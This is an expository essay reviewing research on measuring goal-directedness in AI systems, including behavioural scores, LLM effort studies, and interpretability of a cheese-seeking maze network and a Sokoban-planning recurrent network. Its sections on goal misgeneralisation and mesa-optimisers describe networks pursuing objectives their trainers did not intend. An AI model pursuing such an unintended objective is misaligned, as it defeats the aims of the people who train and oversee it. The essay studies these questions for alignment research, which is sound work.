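Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right at random. Let the utility U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse wants the cheese but isn't perfectly reliable, the hypothesis predicts that it will choose direction d with probability

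p_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

where the sum covers all the available directions. The number β expresses how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost never makes a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues use this formula because it describes the most random behaviour that still achieves a given level of success, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except the goal. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

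MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(d) − log(1/n)]

The average is over the choices the mouse actually makes, and n is the number of options, which is two here. The score therefore measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the mouse's choices than random guessing does.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is 0.69, because exp(0.69) is 2, exp(−0.69) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average logarithm of the prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

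| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

In the last row, the mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as predictable, using a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity.

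Scores add up across decisions, so a longer task allows a higher total. If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, an algorithm can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the goal from one square to four and worked out the best behaviour for each width. The score for the true goal fell as the goal widened, because more ways of behaving reach a wider goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its route better than the true goal did.

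### Cheese that isn't there

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise several objections to this measure, mostly by changing the story about the mouse. In one version there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In each case, they argue, nothing distinguishes pursuing the goal from behaving randomly.

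The formula gives zero in all three cases. If no action affects the utility, p_β is the same for every direction whatever β is, so the hypothesis can't predict better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues proved that this holds for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score anything could get in an empty grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but it is an objection only if the score is meant to measure how much the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues present it as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

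The objection about grain is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one without definitions so precise that they would be useless outside toy examples. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only some kinds. It might want the cheese now, or it might only be trying to stop being hungry.

An observer could settle some of these questions by putting the mouse in a situation where two goals lead to different choices. In the grid with the cliff, for example, the measure is able to identify the narrower of two goals. Other questions don't matter for prediction until circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one.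 If cheese is the mouse's only way to stop being hungry, the mouse will score at least as high for seeking cheese as for seeking relief from hunger. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of these is the means and which is the end, but might be able to if the mouse had a second source of food.

A more specific goal can still always be made to fit at least as well. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. A language model, for example, would be perfectly goal-directed towards the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the list of things its goal can be about, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Either way, the observer has to decide what goes on the list, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily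 on this choice.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind the measure don't allow this circular dependence. Game-theoretic methods do, but they need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Holding the rival's behaviour fixed and treating it as part of the environment partly solves the problem for a single mouse, but the score then applies only when the mouse faces that rival. This seems to seriously limit how far one can extrapolate a score, without making the score meaningless.

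Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a score describes only the relation between a system and the model someone uses to interpret it. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, without assuming that goals inside the agents cause it.

Dennett had already considered the phrase in Rajcic and Søgaard's title. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement by physics alone, and asks whether our status as believers would then exist only in the eye of the beholder. He answers that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective: patterns in human behaviour that support predictions and are visible only from the intentional stance. The same answer applies to the mouse. The observer chooses the variables and the candidate utility functions,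 but anyone who then does the calculation gets the same score, and the mouse's behaviour can count against the hypothesis. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score is relative to a model, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. They are willing to accept such measures as practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions.

### Trying and being able

A low score can also mean that a system wants something and is bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

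GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Each R is an average result. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model's measuring skills would allow it to average 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, GD is two thirds.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave language models three to five blocks and asked them to build the tallest possible tower using two. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find R_capable, they first had each model estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have chosen if its estimates in the main task had been equally accurate.

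Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and continued without doing so. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

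Rajcic and Søgaard accept that conditioning on capability could in theory deal with examples such as the stone. For a stone, R_capable equals R_random, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems right. A weakness of the method is that it measures effort towards a goal stated in the prompt, and a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal efficiently. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which they compare to an animal saving energy.

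### Classifiers that look for goals inside

None of these measures examines the system's internals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start from a behavioural definition of goal-directedness but then try to detect it from a network's activations.

They imagine producing policies, which are complete rules for how to act in each situation, in two ways. In the first, someone picks a reward function that gives reward in only a few places and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. In the second, the reward is spread over everything. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely than the second to produce it. They reason that an agent with rare rewards has to look further ahead. If a classifier is given equal numbers of policies from both methods and assigns one of them a probability p of coming from the first, the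 ratio of the two likelihoods is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 would score 4.

For language models, Xu and Rivera used sparse training in place of sparse rewards. They further trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations. They tested it on copies trained on a second set of problems, and it correctly ranked these copies by how sparse their training had been.

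This shows that the training method leaves a trace that carries over from one dataset to another, but not that the trace is a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the step from sparse reward to sparse correction is an analogy, and they call their evidence preliminary. They did not separately show that the one-token copies plan further ahead or pursue anything more persistently.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a more general objection to such probes. If a goal has many physical forms, a classifier trained on some of them may not recognise the rest. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

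That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The weights determine a network's answer to every input, so if the two tasks call for different answers, the weights must contain information about which task the network learned. The experiment shows only that one way of reading that information failed. Separately trained networks can carry out the same computation with their neurons in a different order, and the classifier had only a list of numbers. (The copies in Xu and Rivera's experiment all came from one original model, so their activations were much easier to compare.) The experiment does support the narrower point that we can't expect a probe to find a goal across independently trained networks just because they share it. Calling the sorting of points into two classes a goal is also a stretch.

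### Eleven channels

A better way to look for a goal inside a network is to study a network that clearly moves toward something and find out what makes it do so. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put.

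During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network moves competently towards something its trainers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork and close to the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter in addition to the number of steps, which is strange because cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. Mini and colleagues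 describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and picked out 11 whose activations were high where the cheese was.

To test these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. This is an interchange intervention with the cheese's position as the variable. In 200 mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry information about the cheese's position, but also something else that affects the network's moves. The contrast was weaker when averaged over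 all the squares of 30 mazes. Action probabilities shifted by 1.26% with cheese from random positions and 0.88% with cheese in the same position, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% respectively for 11 other channels chosen at random. Mini and colleagues concede that this difference is smaller than one would expect if the 11 channels only tracked the cheese.

Another experiment needed no second maze. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The network often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it didn't go there, just as it doesn't always go to real cheese.

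To measure how well they could redirect the network, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean (an average suited to quantities that multiply) of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this came to 0.647 per step when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is under 3%, though the network might still reach the square after a detour. The network was hardest to redirect to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

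Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. Other parts of the network must therefore also encode the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues, who did not find those parts, describe the network's representation of the goal as redundant and spread out.

### Wanting the cheese and seeing it

Most of the edits to the maze network seem to change the location its later layers register for the cheese, while leaving unchanged whatever makes the network go there. Similarly, someone with the wrong address for a restaurant still wants dinner but will walk to the wrong street.

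Another of Mini and colleagues' edits supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they show, the network then behaved just as if they had hidden the cheese, which suggests that the edit stopped it from detecting the cheese rather than reducing its motivation. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect, although it should have strengthened such a desire.

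They found a second vector that attracts the network to the top-right corner. They computed it by comparing a maze with an altered version in which a path reached further into that corner. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, but because the mazes differ in layout, it may instead carry the information that the corner is open. Subtracting the vector did not make the network avoid the corner.

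Editing the network reveals more than watching it, because the edits show which activations affect its choice of direction. They establish that this network has an internal, movable marker for a place it tends to approach. Dennett's strategy attributes beliefs and desires together, and a change in either can often explain the same behaviour. The experiments mostly leave open whether the marker is part of the network's goal or its model of the maze, although Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations.

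### The smallest change that redirects the network

Some alignment researchers have suggested defining a network's goal as the smallest set of parameters that must change for the network to pursue something else just as competently. The definition would make this kind of editing a test for goals in general. If a network keeps its goal separate from its skills, one can redirect it by changing few parameters, just as a construction company will build a different house if it receives different drawings. Other networks may be more like a ball in a bowl, where one has to reshape the bowl to make the ball come to rest somewhere else.

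This would be a bridge principle, since it links "has this goal" to a condition on weights. The maze network is one of the few cases with enough evidence to test it, but it fits poorly. One problem is that Mini and colleagues edited activations rather than weights. They note that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to giving the layer a custom bias term, a number it adds on every input, which makes the edit close to a change of weights. But layers of this kind normally use one bias for a whole channel, and the edit needs a different one at each position, so the original network probably has no weight that one could change to get the same effect.

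The definition also asks for both a small set and competent redirected behaviour, and these conflict. Editing one activation redirects the network some of the time, editing 11 works slightly better, and moving the real cheese works better still. The smallest set is therefore undefined until someone decides how competent the redirected behaviour has to be. If full competence is the standard, the set has to include every redundant copy of the cheese's position, which makes the goal look larger and less separate than it is. Several different sets might also be equally small, as with the rival circuits in networks that compute XOR.

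Editing a network's perception can also satisfy the definition. A change that shifts the apparent position of the cheese makes the network navigate competently to the wrong place, and the smallest change with this effect may well be in its perception.

Finally, it seems possible to have a goal without being easy to retarget. A thermostat has one number that sets its target, while a network might pursue an outcome persistently even though the relevant weights are mixed up with everything else it can do. Retargetability measures how separable a goal is from those other abilities. Still, if changing a few numbers sends a network competently to almost any chosen place, it can't be replaying memorised routes and must have some general method of reaching a marked spot. The maze network partly passes this weaker test. Showing that its method is a search over possible plans, which some definitions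 of a goal require, would take different evidence.

### One preference, many rewards

The statistics on the maze network's choices fit two descriptions of its goals. The network may have two goals, the cheese and the corner, and pursue one or the other depending on the maze's layout. Or it may have a single goal that assigns value to both, but less to whatever is further away.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, they treat a goal's form as its reward function, which assigns a number to each experience. They treat the resulting order of preference over policies as the goal's meaning.

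Different reward functions can express the same preference. Giving the mouse 10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese is equivalent to giving it +1 and −1, because only the order and the relative distances between utilities matter. Some extra rewards also leave the best behaviour unchanged. If the mouse gets an extra point for every step towards the cheese, it could collect points forever by pacing back and forth. But if it also loses a point for every step away, the extra points along any route depend only on where it starts and stops (assuming that later points count as much as earlier ones), and the best behaviour is the same as before. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards must have this general form to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

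Goals are therefore multiply realised at two levels, since many reward functions can express one preference and many sets of weights could encode each function. Two networks can encode different rewards yet have the same goal and the same best behaviour. Which reward function a network encodes may still matter in practice. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more, which are nearly equivalent, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start by choosing a dish. Two networks with different but equivalent rewards might similarly make different mistakes, since neither will behave perfectly.

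MEG, a measure based on behaviour, correctly treats the mouse's two reward scales as the same goal. But it also gives the same score to a utility function and its opposite, so a mouse that always seeks cheese scores the same as one that always flees it, even though their goals are opposites.

Some preferences can't be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what it did earlier. Suppose an agent turns left or right at each of two junctions, and the acceptable policies are those that turn the same way both times. Let the rewards for left and right be L₁ and R₁ at the first junction and L₂ and R₂ at the second. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn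 more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho report a general theorem, which they and several colleagues proved in 2021, that some sets of acceptable policies can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

A reward that depended on both turns would express this preference. But a researcher who looked only for Markov rewards in a network trained to turn the same way twice could infer the wrong goal without noticing. If the network always happened to turn left, a reward for turning left would predict its behaviour perfectly, even if two right turns would have satisfied the preference equally well.

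## A Sokoban-playing network: goals as search over plans

The maze network has a movable marker for the place it tends to approach, but it might get there either by comparing routes or by following learned rules of thumb that usually work. Some alignment researchers care mainly about systems that do something like comparing routes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap itself.

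Training is an optimiser too, since it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and call its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. For example, if training rewards a network for reaching doors and every door in training is red, the mesa-objective might be to reach red things.

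Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the one a system appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective.

### Four parts to look for

To use this definition as a bridge principle, researchers have to divide it into parts that they could find in a network:

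- **Options:** internal states that stand for alternative plans, including plans the network doesn't carry out.
- **A model of consequences:** weights that turn a situation and an action into the situation that follows.
- **A score:** a quantity that ranks the options by how well they meet the objective.
- **A selection rule:** weights that let the highest-scoring option determine the action.

The definition doesn't mention a model of consequences, but Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a network that predicts the outcomes of plans. They also admit that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which would make it hard to say whether a given network is one.

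They offer a rough model of when training will produce search. Let P be the amount of optimisation that training can do, in units that each halve the set of candidates. The network will face N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. Training can spend f(x) units on building a network that does x units of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

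(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and giving a network the ability to do 10 units of search uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 units without search and 60 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without search and 15 with it. Search therefore helps in varied environments. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules give perfect play, so training need not produce search.

### Heuristics instead of search

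*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research training programme, argues that researchers should expect a messy stack of heuristics rather than a clean search procedure. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on habits shaped by years of slower searching, rather than searching through many continuations. These habits approximate the results of optimisation without carrying it out.

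The argument depends on most networks being feed-forward, meaning that information passes through each layer once. To run a procedure ten times, such a network would need ten copies of it in its weights, and heuristics that skip steps would probably make better use of that space. The post predicts that networks trained to solve mazes or play chess, unlike human-designed search programs, won't apply one procedure over and over. It adds that its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, which feed their activations back into the same layers.

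Recent papers offer some support to both sides. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on well-chosen worked examples can teach a transformer depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. With k layers, the network in the proof can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. A fixed number of layers thus limits search less than one might expect, although these transformers also write out intermediate steps, which lets them reuse their layers.

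*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model trained with reinforcement learning to play a game on a three-by-three board. The model chose optimal moves and sometimes wrote out plans for forcing a win, but it often described the board wrongly. In one case, it chose the best move despite reporting two Os and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares. The paper attributes the model's choices to features of the prompt rather than to internal search. Search was already unlikely on such a small board, according to Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

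### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square. The player can push one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have long used the game to test planning programs.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and publicly released a network of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed in 2019. During training, it received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. The 900,000 training levels each had four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The training was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network the rules of the game or a planning procedure.

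The network has about 1.28 million weights. Its first weights, called the encoder, process the picture of the level. After the encoder come three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of numbers matching the squares of the level. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Most of the weights in these layers form kernels, three-by-three tables used to compute a square's activation from that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

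If the network processes the opening picture six extra times before moving, its success rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. It often walks in circles at the start of a level. *Pacing outside the box*, the team's 2024 summary of its experiments, reports that extra processing time at the start eliminates 75% of the circles in the first five steps, which suggests that the circling serves to give the network more time to compute.

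A reader asked in a comment on that post whether the network uses the extra time to search or only to compute more complex features of the picture, as a deeper feed-forward network would. Success rates can't distinguish these possibilities, so the next step was to examine the weights.

### Plans stored square by square

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them, the path channels, hold plans. A strong activation at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the player will move in a particular direction from there. For example, a "box right" channel is active at the squares from which the network will push a box right. Twenty path channels concern boxes, ten concern the player, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight extract the next move, eight mostly mark targets,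 and 21 are unlabeled because the researchers couldn't work out what they do.

The path channels predict moves up to about 50 steps ahead. When a square from which a box will later move in a given direction is compared with one from which it won't, the channels for that direction are more active at the first square over 95% of the time. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the moves after that. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, because the long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

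### One plan on nine squares

Suppose a box is at the top left of nine open squares and the target is at the bottom right, with enough room around them for the player. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Once the network has found both routes, the active directions are

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Box: down and right | Right | Down |
| Middle | Down | | Down |
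| Bottom | Right | Right | Target |

In simplified form, the network builds and resolves such a plan as follows:

1. Encoder kernels detect the box and activate "down" and "right" there. Others detect the target and work backwards, activating "right" on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each chain in a straight line. "Down" at the top left activates "down" at the middle left, while "right" at the bottom centre activates "right" at the bottom left, one square further from the target.
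3. Turning kernels, which have smaller weights, pass activation from one direction to another. "Down" at the middle left activates "right" at the bottom left, so the chain from the box meets the chain from the target.
4. The target and any walls add negative activation, which stops the chains from running past them.
5. At the box's square, "down" and "right" compete. Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the other.

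In a made-up example of the last step, "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each loses half of the other's strength in every round. After one round they are at 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are at 0.25 and 0.025, so "down" is now ten times as strong as "right". This calculation leaves out self-reinforcement, which keeps the winner from fading too. In Taufeeque and colleagues' example, with the same two routes, "down" won because its self-reinforcing weights were slightly stronger. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both plans stayed active.

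The player must stand above the box to push it down, so another kernel copies "box down" into "player down" one square higher. The player's channels build a path to that square in the same way, and the channels for the next move then read the direction at the player's current square.

### Backing out of a dead end

A chain that starts well may still run into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues show an example on a 20-by-20 level, where a chain extending backwards from the target reaches a junction at which it could continue straight or turn. It goes straight because the extension kernels have larger weights than the turning kernels, and it later turns a corner and hits a wall.

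The wall produces strong negative activation, which the extension kernels carry back along the chain just as they carried positive activation forwards. This weakens the chain as far back as the junction, where the network can then select the other branch. When the researchers forced the activation near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

They repeated this kind of edit on 512 levels, at points where a plan had faded next to a square with negative activation. Making the negative activation positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative activation in those channels also comes from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding stuck boxes. The explanation is therefore well supported for long-term channels but less complete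 for short-term ones.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what different groups of channels had retained from earlier steps, but still let them process the latest pictures.

| Channels without their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

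The middle row shows that the path channels don't matter more only because there are more of them. The last row isn't zero, so the other channels also retain something useful.

The researchers also edited channels to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen. This succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels and at least 98.9% of the time with the two groups that extract the next move. It succeeded only 53.2% of the time with the player's own channels, partly because they control the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test didn't exclude pushes. Earlier edits that used probes for planned moves had succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

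Another experiment changed the weights. On grids much larger than those in training, the chains fade before they meet. If the kernels that maintain the network's memory are simply too weak for such distances, strengthening them should help. Multiplying them by 1.2 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously failed. Multiplying by 1.4 was too much. On the 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't back out, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. (Since the network's final weights fit only 10-by-10 grids, the researchers used a small probe to read its moves on larger ones.)

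This is good evidence that the explanation captures something general, because it led to a repair that worked outside the training conditions. But strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that maintain the memory, so other channels must also help sustain long plans.

The kernels are also less regular than the five steps suggest. The forward and backward patterns are clear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual "box down" kernels they display don't show the ideal pattern. The claim about extension is therefore about what many kernels do together.

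Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for plans and next moves in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. This supports using one translation for a family of networks, much as Kim recommended for minds. The translation doesn't cover other designs, which may learn a different algorithm. For instance, a feed-forward network trained on the same game solves 59.4% of the medium levels, and we can't learn how it does so from the recurrent network's kernels.

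### Which parts of the definition it meets

The four parts of the definition fare differently:

| Part | Found in the weights | Found in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Kernels that start and extend chains | Alternative routes, active together |
| Model of consequences | Kernels for extending, turning and stopping | Chains that mostly follow legal moves |
| Score | No separate part | Strength of the path channels |
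| Selection rule | Kernels through which directions compete | One direction survives |

The model of consequences has the best support. Its kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and the network applies them to every square of every level. The model is still limited, because the network mostly plans for each box separately. A conventional search program represents the positions of all the boxes together and predicts how each move changes the whole arrangement.

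The network also has alternatives to select from, since it builds a second route and then discards it. Routes share squares and channels, and each layer holds its own version of the plan, so the alternatives aren't stored as separate entries on a list. Routes compete at individual squares, so the network never has to compare two complete plans.

The claim that the network searches over plans is weakest on how it scores them. Taufeeque and colleagues call the path activations analogous to a value function, the part of a planning program that estimates how good a position or plan is. Strong activations help a route survive, and evidence against a route at one end spreads to the other. But the same activations also represent the route itself, and the same kernels both lengthen it and update its strength. The researchers did not identify any component that evaluates a finished plan.

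The network represents where the targets are, which is a fact about the level. The objective of getting boxes onto them is implicit in how the encoder kernels start chains. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post that proposes an internal definition of goals to complement behavioural ones, requires that a system can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues it. One might test this by changing the encoder kernels to start chains from some other kind of square. If the unchanged extension kernels then built good routes to those squares, the goal would be separable after all, though the edit might only make the network misrepresent those squares as targets.

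### Why it takes short routes

The network usually pushes boxes along short routes, and training penalised every step, so it might score plans partly by their length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it got there. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

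The path channels therefore don't record a route's length. Chains grow at a limited speed, so in ordinary play a short route usually connects first and suppresses competing routes before they are complete. The mechanism selects routes that connect early and strongly, which makes the network seem to prefer short ones. This is a small, harmless case of a behavioural objective differing from a mesa-objective. To separate the two, the researchers had to put the network in a state that it might never reach by itself, which shows why they are hard to tell apart by observation.

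A separate output of the network estimates future reward, and the researchers think it probably counts the active squares in the plan. Training uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but the network doesn't use it to choose between routes.

### "Planning-like" or a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues have described the network sometimes cautiously and sometimes boldly. *Pacing outside the box* called it a mesa-optimiser in 2024, before anyone had worked out its mechanism. The 2025 paper describes parts "analogous to" those of search and stresses that the reverse-engineering is partial, yet its discussion concludes that the network settles whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. The team published the work in 2026 under a plainer title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which mentions neither search nor a value function. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering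 a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe a "planning-like capability" and "sort of a value function", but also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

The bold claim about the whole network can't be more certain than the cautious claims about its parts. The network is a learned optimiser if an objective counts as explicitly represented whenever some internal quantity determines which plan survives. But if the objective must be identifiable separately from the plans, the evidence so far doesn't establish that the network is one. The definition allows both readings, so we couldn't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind.

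The looser reading includes some very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier experiment with a network that solves mazes containing exactly one route between any two points. Judging from its successive outputs, the network seems to mark the dead ends and spread those marks back to the junctions until only the route remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but describes its range of goals as too narrow to tell us much about more capable systems. The network probably doesn't rank options, since only one route exists.

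Both cases count against the prediction that trained networks won't solve such problems by repeating one procedure. But both networks are recurrent, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* made an exception for recurrence. The Sokoban network also partly fits that paper's picture, because it evidently combines a clean search procedure with a collection of heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word "heuristics" for the 21 unlabelled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels. They believe that these channels affect moves only through the path channels. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle that seems irrelevant sometimes changes the chosen plan.

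### Whether competence guarantees structure

Examining weights in this way is slow, so it would help if capable behaviour guaranteed a particular internal structure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, under suitable assumptions, a system that behaves as if it has a goal will also have one internally, though it notes that a maze-solver could use either good heuristics or depth-first search. A commenter replied that the two methods would behave differently on some mazes, even if they matched on every maze anyone had tried.

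Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a guarantee for one part of the definition, the model of consequences. Their agent receives a goal and a history of events, and chooses an action. Its goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as visiting one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change;
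- the agent can get from every state to every other;
- the agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random;
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

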